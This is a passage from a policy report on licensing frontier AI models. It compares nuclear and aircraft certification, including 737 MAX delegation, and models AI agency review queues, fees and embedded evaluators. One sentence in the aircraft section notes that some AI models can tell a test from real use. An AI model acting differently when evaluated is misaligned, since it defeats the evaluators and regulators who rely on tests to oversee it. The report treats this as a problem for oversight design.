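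Koomey and colleagues add that 40% of US nuclear cancellations came before Three Mile Island. More recent history also suggests approval was often not the main obstacle. The NRC issued combined licenses for 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners of two others, at VC Summer in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* faults the previous licensing process because only two reactors became operational in nearly 40 years. Licensing cannot be the only reason the other 12 approved reactors were not finished, although the expense of meeting the licenses' terms may have contributed.

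Standard designs seem to help, within limits. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel report that the second reactor of a given model costs 12.4% less, but only if the same firm manages both projects. However, their estimate that 1% more experience cuts costs by 0.124% implies a saving nearer 8% when experience doubles. Construction took longer when a country was building many different models at once, perhaps in part because the regulator had to assess each one. In the United States, other cost increases exceeded any savings from repetition. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the first plant built was the cheapest for three of the four most common standard designs.

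Political structure is another possible explanation. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) argues that the power of local and regional governments helps explain why construction times rose in the West and stayed short in East Asia. Shoreham fits this argument because state and local officials did more than the NRC to keep it closed.

### The harm from replacement power

When a regulator stops a reactor, another plant usually supplies the electricity instead. Circular A-4 tells agencies to count side effects such as the harm from that plant, which it calls countervailing risks. These are easy to miss because the people harmed live near a different plant and are often a different agency's responsibility.

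Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied the 1985 shutdown of the Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Coal plants replaced the lost power almost unit for unit. Severnini compared births in counties where coal plants increased their output with births in counties where they did not. Where the concentration of particles in the air rose above 50 micrograms per cubic meter, babies were about 134 grams lighter. He found no significant effect at lower concentrations.

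The shutdowns may have been right. NRC inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and an outside review found that operators could not safely shut down the Sequoyah reactors in an accident. The study measures harm from closing the plants but does not compare it with the harm from accidents that might have happened had they stayed open. The plants already had licenses, so closing them was more like recalling a product than refusing a license. A regulator that withdrew AI models could cause the same kind of harm if users switched to something more dangerous.

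In Japan, the harm came mainly through higher electricity prices, which rose when utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuel after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in 2019 that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied, slightly more than an earlier estimate of deaths from the evacuation.

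Estimates are much larger for the plants that were never built. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* finds that the 1986 accident slowed the growth of nuclear power, mostly through construction delays in democracies. The paper's baseline estimate, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, is 389 fewer plants worldwide and more than 318 million lost years of life in democratic countries. The calculation extends the earlier growth trend for 38 years. It has the same weakness as Peltzman's forecast of new drugs, since cheap gas or high construction costs might have ended the trend anyway. The study also finds that the delays kept older, less safe reactors in use for longer, which means that a rule that slows new products can raise the risk it aims to reduce. This finding depends less on a long forecast.

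All these studies measure the harm from having less nuclear power. To attribute some of that harm to licensing, an analyst would need to know how much of the shortfall licensing caused, and the research on construction costs does not show this.

### Accidents that did not happen

The benefit of nuclear licensing is the accidents it prevented, which nobody can observe. Gilbert and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of 216 nuclear accidents and incidents, most of them far smaller than Chernobyl. It estimates a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, or about 0.5% to 1.2% a year. Fukushima cost an estimated $166 billion, so the expected loss is roughly $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion a year worldwide, or $2 million to $5 million for each of about 400 reactors. The expected loss is higher if some accidents would cost as much as Chernobyl, an estimated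 $259 billion.

But this is the risk that remains under licensing. The benefit of the license depends on how much greater the risk would be without it. The table below gives a rough calculation, and the multiples in its first column are invented.

| Risk without licensing, as a multiple of today's | Expected loss that licensing prevents worldwide, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
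| 2 | 0.8 to 1.9 |
| 10 | 7 to 17 |

An analyst cannot tell from the accident record which row is right, because no country has run a large nuclear program without some kind of licensing. Without licensing, owners would still have reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy a plant worth billions. But laws in many countries limit owners' liability to a fraction of the damage from a severe accident, so they would probably take less care than the public would want.

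Three Mile Island is evidence both for and against licensing. The reactor had received its operating license about a year before it partly melted down in 1979, so the license did not prevent the accident. But the reactor's containment building, which the licensing rules required, kept most of the radioactive material inside. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable building. A design standard enforced by other means could also have required containment, but approval before construction has an advantage because adding such a structure to a finished plant is extremely expensive.

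### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the White House have concluded that the NRC is too slow. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the agency to review applications more efficiently and create an expedited process for new reactors. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. According to Power Magazine, it gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors, 12 months to decide on the continued operation of existing ones, and 18 months to rewrite its regulations.

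In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, its first new framework for reactor licensing since 1989. Earlier rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 applies to any type of reactor and lets companies use risk analysis to determine many of the safety requirements. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and say application costs could fall by half. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that Congress called for such a framework in 2019 and set a deadline of 2027.

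The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in effect since May 15, loosened the rules for hearings the agency must hold on some applications. In July, the agency proposed a broader overhaul of reactor licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) then listed December 29 as the expected date of the final version, about five weeks after the order's November 23 deadline.

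It is too early to know how these changes will affect cost or safety. The effects will also be hard to study, because the NRC is changing its standards along with its deadlines. The July proposals included revised radiation protection rules. If new reactors turn out cheaper or more dangerous, researchers will struggle to tell whether faster decisions or looser standards were responsible.

### Lessons for an AI license

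An analyst who estimates the cost of an AI license from its initial requirements alone will probably underestimate it. Nuclear requirements accumulated after accidents, lawsuits and new research, and AI requirements could grow faster because the technology changes faster. If the cost of compliance rose by 10% a year, it would nearly double in seven years. An AI agency could adopt its own backfit rule, under which any new demand on a pending application must improve safety substantially and enough to justify its cost. The rule would need an exception for newly discovered dangers, which could be wide, as it is in the nuclear rule. The agency should also periodically add up the cost of all its requirements.

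The combined license is harder to copy for AI. The NRC can approve a reactor before construction because engineers can predict much of its behavior from the design. Before training, an AI agency would have only rough forecasts of how a model will behave, so it could not promise a release license until the developer had already paid for training. A developer with training authorization would therefore still face the main risk of the old two-step system, that the agency might not let it sell the finished product. The agency may also find it harder to refuse a model that cost $1 billion to train than a proposal on paper. Setting release conditions early would reduce the developer's uncertainty but not remove it.

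A clean record would also be weak evidence that an AI license works. If an agency approved ten models a year for 30 years and none caused a catastrophe, the record would still be statistically consistent with a risk of up to about 1% per model, even assuming all the models were equally risky. Nuclear engineers partly solve this problem by calculating the chance of a severe accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and by studying minor incidents that could have become worse. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model, but they can report incidents and near misses. A regulator could collect those reports under the disclosure option, without requiring a license.

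## What studies of aircraft certification found

Passengers boarded domestic flights on US airlines more than 811 million times in 2019. With that much traffic, aviation regulators can count accidents rather than calculate their probability, as nuclear regulators must. Investigators also publish what they learn after a serious crash. The evidence on aircraft is therefore unusually useful for studying how licensing fails. It is less useful for estimating the value of licensing, because every airliner needs a license and the nearest thing to a comparison group is home-built airplanes.

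### Five layers of approval

The FAA approves an airliner and its use in layers.

| Layer | Approval | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Type certificate | The design meets the safety standards |
| Production | Production certificate | The factory can build copies that match the design |
| Each aircraft | Airworthiness certificate | This copy matches the design and is safe to operate |
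| Airline | Air carrier certificate | The company can run and maintain its fleet safely |
| Crew | Pilot and other personal certificates | The person has the necessary skill |

A release license for an AI model resembles the first layer. The second and third layers matter little for AI because copies of a model are identical. Most AI proposals have no equivalent of the last two layers, however. The FAA can accept a design that would be dangerous in untrained hands because only trained people may fly it. An AI agency could get part of that protection by licensing some models for vetted users only.

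Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls certification perhaps the most time-consuming step in bringing a new aircraft into operation. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, although the aircraft revised a 1967 design. Boeing was still designing and testing the airplane for most of those five years, so most of that time was not delay in the economic sense. A developer waiting for a license for a finished AI model would have no such work left to do on it.

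The FAA doesn't have the staff to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the findings on its behalf. It has delegated work in some form for more than 50 years. Under the current program, which dates from 2005, a company sets up and pays a unit of its own employees to represent the FAA. They are supposed to handle routine, low-risk items and leave new or safety-critical designs to the agency. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

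Delegation lowers the cost of a license, but it can also lower the benefit. When an employee of the applicant decides that a part meets the standard, the approval is close to the self-certification that car makers do without a license.

### The 737 MAX

The most detailed account of a delegated approval is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the delegated tasks included the plans for flight controls and the stabilizer, which covered the system that later failed.

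That system, software called MCAS, relied on a single sensor and pushed the airplane's nose down when the sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During flight tests, Boeing changed MCAS so that each activation could move the stabilizer about four times as far. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the change. Boeing had completed its failure analysis before the change and did not repeat it. In a later review, the company concluded that this broke no rule. An AI developer could similarly test one version of a model and release a later one.

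Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manual. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The crew's written report left out important details. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

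At $14.2 million per statistical life, the 346 deaths amount to a loss of $4.9 billion. The House investigators counted eight US citizens among the victims of the second crash. If those eight were the only US citizens or residents killed in either crash, an analysis under the 2003 Circular would include about $114 million of that loss in its main total and report the rest separately.

### The risk estimate between the crashes

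In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life. The FAA still let the airplane fly because it had sent pilots emergency instructions and expected a fix by July 2019.

This might have seemed tolerable given the FAA's figures. Its estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years works out to one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months make roughly 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was between 2% and 3%. But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly when MCAS misfired. If one in ten did, the chance would be above 20%. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The FAA's top safety official later told the House investigators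 that he had not known about the test.

The 2018 estimate of the 737 MAX's crash risk probably understated the danger, although an FAA representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* said such analyses often overstate it. The estimate implied about one crash every two years for a fleet of thousands, but the MAX had two in its first two years with fewer than 400 aircraft. HSToday reports that the inspector general's later review found the FAA had broadly followed its process for assessing risk after an accident. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* lists what the process lacked, including current guidance and measured data on how people react. The National Academies also reviewed the method, but The Columbian reports that the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the expert panel.

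The FAA grounded the airplane three days after the second crash, the last major aviation authority to do so. FLYING reports that senior officials overruled engineers who had urged an immediate grounding. AVweb, describing the same review, reports that officials were waiting for more detailed flight data and did not override a recommendation. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

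The case counts against testing and recall as well as against delegated approval. After the first crash, the FAA had the power to withdraw the airplane and a written estimate of further crashes, but it did not act until after a second crash. A regulator that had never approved the airplane might have acted sooner, though, because an official who has approved a product may be slow to admit the mistake.

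### How much of the blame belongs to delegation

The House investigators concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees delegated to act for the FAA reported undue pressure. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that in some cases the same engineer designed an item and then approved it for the agency. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff for about 1,500 Boeing delegates, and that the office asked detailed questions about MCAS only after the first crash.

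But keeping the work inside the agency might not have been enough. The House investigation also describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and it blamed gaps in that process, including poor guidance on adding new technology to an old model. Reviewing only what has changed saves a great deal of work, but it can miss how a new part interacts with the rest of the aircraft.

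Delegation had also coincided with an excellent safety record. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, although that figure leaves out foreign airlines that fly American-built aircraft. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation puts the worldwide rate for 2017, the safest year on record, at 12.2 deaths per billion passengers, or about 50 deaths among 4.1 billion passengers. The two MAX crashes killed seven times as many people in less than five months, so a good average had obscured one very harmful approval, as it had with Vioxx.

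Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, enacted on December 27, 2020. The act kept delegation but made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say in who serves as a delegate, and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with delegates' work. The FAA may no longer delegate review of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA also considered moving delegated work to independent third parties, whose position would be closer to that of the outside assessors some AI companies now host.

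The FAA has since run something close to an experiment. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternating weeks, and the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both. It returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026. The comparison supports delegating this final step for each airplane, but it is much weaker evidence about delegation in general, because the same factory built the aircraft under the same FAA inspections whoever issued the certificate, and an airworthiness certificate would not have caught a design flaw like MCAS.

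### The 2016 rewrite of the small-airplane rules

An agency can also reduce the cost of a license by changing the standard. In 2016 the FAA replaced detailed design requirements for airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats with performance standards, though manufacturers still need a type certificate. Industry bodies write technical standards that the FAA can accept as one way to comply.

The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) describes how the agency had tightened its old rules to keep up with fast, complex small airplanes, so that simple ones had to meet the same requirements. Novel designs often needed an exemption or special conditions, which took time and money. An advisory committee that included manufacturers reported a common industry view that avoiding novelty was the only way to reduce the business risk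 of certification. The committee also called the old rules a major barrier to fitting safer equipment. Its members had an interest in lighter rules, but the FAA agreed that certification took excessive time and resources.

The agency's impact analysis lists two kinds of cost and two kinds of benefit. It does not strictly match them, but its explanation suggests the pairing below.

| 2015 $ million | Cost | Benefit, undiscounted | Benefit at 3% | Benefit at 7% |
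|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall and spin requirements; safety benefits | 0.8 | 17.9 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| Other costs; savings in certification | 3.1 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Total (rounded) | 3.9 | 27.8 | 18.3 | 11.0 |

The rule's benefits exceed its costs at either discount rate. But if the pairing is right, most of the net benefit comes from a stricter safety requirement, and certification savings exceed their costs by only $1.8 million at 7%. The total safety benefit is about equal to the value the department placed on avoiding two deaths in those years. The summary has no separate figure for the benefit of safer equipment that the old rules kept out, which could be the largest effect.

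Like most of the drug studies, this analysis is more useful for designing a license than for valuing one. Detailed AI tests written in 2027 could soon force developers to seek exemptions for newer, safer methods. Performance standards would remain useful for longer, but they leave someone else, probably an industry body, to work out the details. *A Break from Tradition* (Griffin and Takahashi, 2023) argues that the 2016 rule may be legally vulnerable.

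### Aircraft without an approved design

Hobbyists who build their own airplanes don't need an approved design. The FAA or its delegate inspects the aircraft and issues an experimental certificate, and the owner must then complete a period of test flights. Comparing these airplanes with factory-built ones therefore means comparing light licensing with stricter licensing.

A study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates crashes, found that from 2001 to 2011 amateur-built aircraft had more than twice the accident rate of comparable aircraft and more than three times the fatal accident rate (General Aviation News, 2012). Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety* gives the 2010 rates as 21.17 accidents per 100,000 flight hours for amateur-built aircraft and 9.49 for comparable aircraft.

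Some of the gap is unrelated to approval, because people who build airplanes differ from people who buy them, and many accidents happen while the pilot is still learning to fly an unfamiliar aircraft. The NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012) found that accidents cluster early in an aircraft's life and shortly after resale. Of 224 accidents in 2011, 14 happened on a new owner's first flight in a used aircraft. Structural failures, which a design review should be good at preventing, were uncommon.

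The ATSB's *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2* found a gap of similar size in Australia, where amateur-built aircraft had three times the accident rate of comparable factory-built ones from 1988 to 2010. Pilots in the amateur-built accidents had more total experience but less on the type they were flying. Mechanical problems, mostly engine failures, started more than half of the amateur-built accidents and remained more common than in factory-built aircraft after the test period. This is harder to explain by the pilots alone, and suggests that approved products are more reliable.

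Kitplanes' *Homebuilt Aircraft Safety 1998-2008* instead finds accident rates comparable to those of certified fleets, based on almost 2,000 accidents over nine years. Some of the disagreement may come from the denominator, because if homebuilt aircraft fly fewer hours a year, a rate per aircraft will make them look safer than a rate per hour. Certification probably reduces the accident rate by between zero and 50%, a range too wide for a confident benefit estimate even with thousands of accidents to study.

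The FAA has nevertheless widened the use of lighter approval. Its rule on light-sport aircraft, published on July 24, 2025, removed the old weight limit and allowed airplanes with up to four seats (DLA Piper, *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule*, 2025). These aircraft qualify through performance-based standards (Holland & Knight, 2025). The manufacturer declares that its design complies and does not need a type certificate. The rule could make flying safer if it draws people away from homebuilt aircraft, or more dangerous if it draws them away from fully certified ones. It took effect 90 days after publication, so there has been little time for accident data to show which effect is larger.

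### Why aviation is the most favorable precedent

US airlines make about 10.5 million to 11 million flights a year. If none had a fatal accident in a year, statisticians could be fairly confident that the risk was below about one in 3.5 million per flight. After thirty years of AI licensing without a catastrophe, they could conclude only that the risk was below about 1% per model. People use AI models far more often than they fly, so developers could collect good data on everyday failures. But one successful criminal may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and attempts at misuse are not independent trials, because criminals copy methods that work.

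Aviation investigators have a wreck and usually two flight recorders, and they don't work for the regulator whose approval of the aircraft they may have to criticize. Indonesia published its final report on the Lion Air crash within a year. By contrast, the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. The useful records are on the developer's servers, or on the attacker's computer if the attacker downloaded the model's weights.

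Pilots and mechanics also share information about near misses. NASA runs a confidential system where they can report their own mistakes, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI developers have commercial reasons to keep their failures private, and some failures would be dangerous to publish because they would show others how to defeat a safeguard.

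The FAA and manufacturers broadly agree on how to test whether a wing will hold or an airplane will recover from a stall. Unlike those tests, AI evaluations must account for attackers who look for weaknesses in a model and for some models that can distinguish a test from real use. Even in aviation, agreed tests exist mainly for familiar products. Holland & Knight describes a 2026 bill meant to improve type certification for new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, including those that have no standards yet.

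A defender of AI licensing could reply that aviation didn't start with these advantages. Congress required federal licenses for aircraft and pilots in 1926, when there was little systematic knowledge of why airplanes crashed, and the record grew afterwards. Incident reporting could build a similar record for AI, and the state laws already require some of it. Calculating incident rates would also require developers to disclose how much people use each model and to adopt the same definition of an incident. Outside investigators would need access to the records.

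Regulators can learn about ordinary failures from reports, but this takes time. In 2026 the inspector general was still urging the FAA to do more about an engine problem that had filled two MAX aircraft with smoke in 2023, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The 737 has been in service for more than half a century, so a lesson that takes three years to learn is still useful. Most AI models will have successors within three years, and a lesson will carry over only if it concerns something the models share, such as a common type of safeguard. Many aviation lessons also came from crashes that killed at most a few hundred people each, but a regulator cannot plan to learn about the worst AI risks by waiting for accidents.

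## Agency capacity and the length of review

The delay a license causes depends on the agency's staff as much as on the law, so an analyst has to forecast the length of review before estimating the cost of the delay. The agency's budget determines how many reviews it can finish in a year. The analyst can compare that capacity with the number of applications to estimate the average time from filing to decision.

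### What CAISI has now

CAISI is the obvious candidate to run a federal license, but it is very small. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) shows that the $10 million from Congress was part of $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because the loan covered only those two years, $10 million may be the better guide to future funding.

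ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* (the center's new abbreviation) describes six small teams, none of which was hiring in September. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials were about to leave for the White House, a serious loss for an organization of this size.

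DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, plans to give its AI Security Institute £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2029/30, about eight times the $10 million from Congress. The institute has more than 100 technical staff. As The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) points out, it has no regulatory power, so it doesn't have to write decisions that will survive in court. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That figure exaggerates the gap, because the number of frontier models to test doesn't grow with the size of the government.

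The figures below for the three established licensing agencies are rounded and predate the federal staff cuts of 2025.

| Body | Budget a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million to $15 million | Six small teams |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| FDA, human drugs | More than $2 billion | More than 5,000 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $950 million | About 2,800 |
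| FAA, aviation safety | About $1.8 billion | About 7,500, including more than 1,300 in aircraft certification |

Many of the people counted in the last three rows inspect factories, reactors and airlines that already have approval. An AI agency would need fewer inspectors at first, but it would still need some to enforce the conditions of its licenses.

### From budget to capacity

The inputs in the following example are invented unless a source is named. Suppose one review takes two person-years. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 for benefits and overhead. A review then costs $700,000 in staff time, and an agency with 36 reviewers can finish 18 a year for $12.6 million.

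If CAISI spent about 61% of a $15 million budget on reviewers, it could employ 26, enough for 13 reviews a year. With a $10 million budget and the same share, it could employ 17 and finish eight or nine reviews a year. The 61% share is a high estimate because the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, and reviewing models before release is only part of that work.

Someone also has to write the tests. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything in the plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The larger budget includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, but only $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. It expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic for tests of hacking skills, because a test no longer helps reviewers tell new models apart once they all pass it.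 The Star reported in May that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much faster at a 32-step network attack that would take a skilled person 20 hours.

### From capacity to waiting time

Suppose developers file 12 applications a year and the agency can complete *C* reviews a year. The simplest model of a queue assumes that applications arrive at random and independently, and that the staff take them in order, working together on one at a time. It also assumes that review times vary at random, and that the time already spent on a review doesn't help predict how much longer it will take.

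Let *W* be the average time from filing to decision, in years. If 12 applications arrive each year and each stays for *W* years, the agency has 12*W* of them on hand on average. A new applicant has to wait for all of those reviews and then for its own, and each takes 1/*C* years on average. Therefore:

*W* = (12*W* + 1)/*C*

Multiplying both sides by *C* and collecting the terms in *W* gives:

*W* = 1/(*C* − 12)

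At *C* = 18, for example, the agency has two applications on hand on average. A new application must wait for those two reviews and its own, which at about 20 days each takes about two months. Each of the last two columns of the table changes one assumption.

| Capacity (*C*) | Cost of reviewers, $ million a year | Mean time, basic model | Mean time if every review takes equally long | Mean time if developers file in groups of four |
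|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9.1 | 12 months | 6.5 months | 30 months |
| 18 | 12.6 | 2 months | 1.3 months | 5 months |
| 24 | 16.8 | 1 month | 0.75 months | 2.5 months |

The wait depends on spare capacity. An agency with *C* = 13 spends only about four weeks reviewing each model, which waits in line for the other 11 months. Raising *C* from 13 to 18 costs $3.5 million a year and eventually saves 120 model-months of delay, or less than $1,000 per model-day. Raising it further to 24 costs another $4.2 million and saves 12 more model-months, or about $11,500 per model-day. Both increases are well worth the money if a day of delay costs anything close to the $1 million per model assumed in the baseline example.

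These figures are long-run averages, and some applications would take longer. At *C* = 18, about one in seven would take more than four months. At *C* = 13, the backlog builds up so slowly that if an agency started with an empty queue, applications would still take only about seven months on average after five years. If *C* is 12 or less, the backlog grows indefinitely.

Clustering of applications is a serious problem because developers respond to each other's launches. The release of Fable 5 and the planned launch of GPT-5.6 were 17 days apart. If applications arrive in randomly timed groups of four, the mean time from application to decision is two and a half times as long, at any capacity, as it would be if the same yearly number arrived individually at random.

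Assuming that everyone works on one model at a time makes the agency look fast. Capacity for 24 reviews a year could instead mean four separate teams that each take two months per model, which would make the mean time about 2.2 months. Some tests also take a fixed number of weeks no matter how many people run them. An analyst should ask for the shortest feasible review time as well as the yearly capacity.

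The number of applications could change too. If the agency refused a quarter of all applications and the developers always reapplied, it would receive 16 a year instead of 12, and at *C* = 18 the mean time for each would rise from two months to six. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers change their models almost weekly. If every update needed approval, five developers with weekly updates would file 260 applications a year, far more than the agency could review. Developers would probably respond to a long queue by saving up improvements for one large application. That would shorten the queue, but users would wait longer for the improvements, and the agency's statistics would not record that delay.

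### Pay, computing power and fees

Funding alone may not be enough to fill the posts. The salary of $195,200 is the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. CAISI also requires US citizenship and in-person work. The Institute for Progress suggests using special hiring authorities to pay senior staff more, and Congress gave the FDA a similar power in 2016. A new agency should still expect vacancies, so an analyst should calculate *C* from the posts the agency is likely to fill.

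Estimates of the cost of computing power vary with where the tests take place. The Institute for Progress puts computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Spread over ten years at a 7% discount rate, the setup cost equals $22 million to $39 million a year, more than the cost of all the reviewers in the example. Testing on the developer's computers would be much cheaper, but the developer could see the tests and control the conditions.

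User fees would make the agency less dependent on Congress. The FDA charged about $4.7 million for a new drug application with clinical data in fiscal year 2026, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants a little over $300 an hour, with a reduced rate for advanced reactors. AI developers could afford similar fees. *Certified Safe* projected in 2024 that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if trends held.

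But a fee that covers only the average cost of a review would be too low. In the example, 12 fees of $700,000 would pay for 24 reviewers and exactly 12 reviews a year, and the backlog would grow indefinitely. The fee would have to be $1.05 million to reach *C* = 18 and $1.4 million to reach *C* = 24. The extra money would pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle, which critics could easily portray as waste.

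Fees also give the industry influence. Drug companies negotiate the terms of their fees with the FDA every five years, and an AI agency would depend on fees from a few companies. Since a fee is a transfer, the analyst should count the cost of the reviewers' time once, whoever pays for it.

### Ways to shorten the queue

Automatic approval after a deadline limits the wait, but an agency that receives 12 applications a year and can review only 10 must approve at least two without a complete review, whatever the deadline. These will probably include the hardest cases, which take longest. Even an agency that can keep up may rush its decisions as a deadline approaches, as Carpenter's disputed drug data suggest.

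A priority lane shortens the wait for some applications by lengthening it for others. If four of the 12 applications go to the front of the line at *C* = 18, their mean time falls to about 1.2 months and the mean for the other eight rises to about 2.4 months, so the overall mean is still two months. A priority lane is useful if the agency can identify the models whose delay would do most harm, such as one that fixes a security flaw, but it also lets officials favor a company. A separate lane for quick reviews does reduce the overall mean, because a minor update no longer waits behind a long inquiry.

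The agency could also start its review during training, as in *Certified Safe*. That would shorten the wait without reducing the number of reviewers the agency needs.

Private verifiers would add capacity outside the federal pay scale. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's version, in which the government would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that neither this bill nor the Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. As drafted, the verifiers would not replace a licensing agency's decision, though an agency could base a license on their reports.

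Developers would pay these verifiers, and Sexton warns that badly designed ones could become rubber stamps. Ball proposes several competing private bodies, which the government would authorize and oversee. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition could reduce prices and waiting times, but verifiers might also compete by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, which government staff would have to enforce. The FAA office that supervised Boeing's delegates was very thinly staffed, so an analyst should count supervision as part of the cost of private review.

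Some outside assessors already work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* compares the METR employees to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

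An embedded assessor already knows the company's systems when an application arrives, which could save the agency weeks of work. The agency could rely on the assessor's findings only if it received the full report, because a passage the company removes to protect a trade secret may also explain why a safeguard fails. The agency would also need the report before its own deadline, even if the company asked to delay publication. A licensing law would have to guarantee both. Without such a law, the analyst should count the assessors' work as part of the baseline, not as agency capacity.

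All these bodies recruit from the same small group of experts. METR is already working at both companies. If a new agency hired 50 evaluators away from such organizations, total capacity would grow by far fewer than 50 people.

### An agency that Congress underfunds

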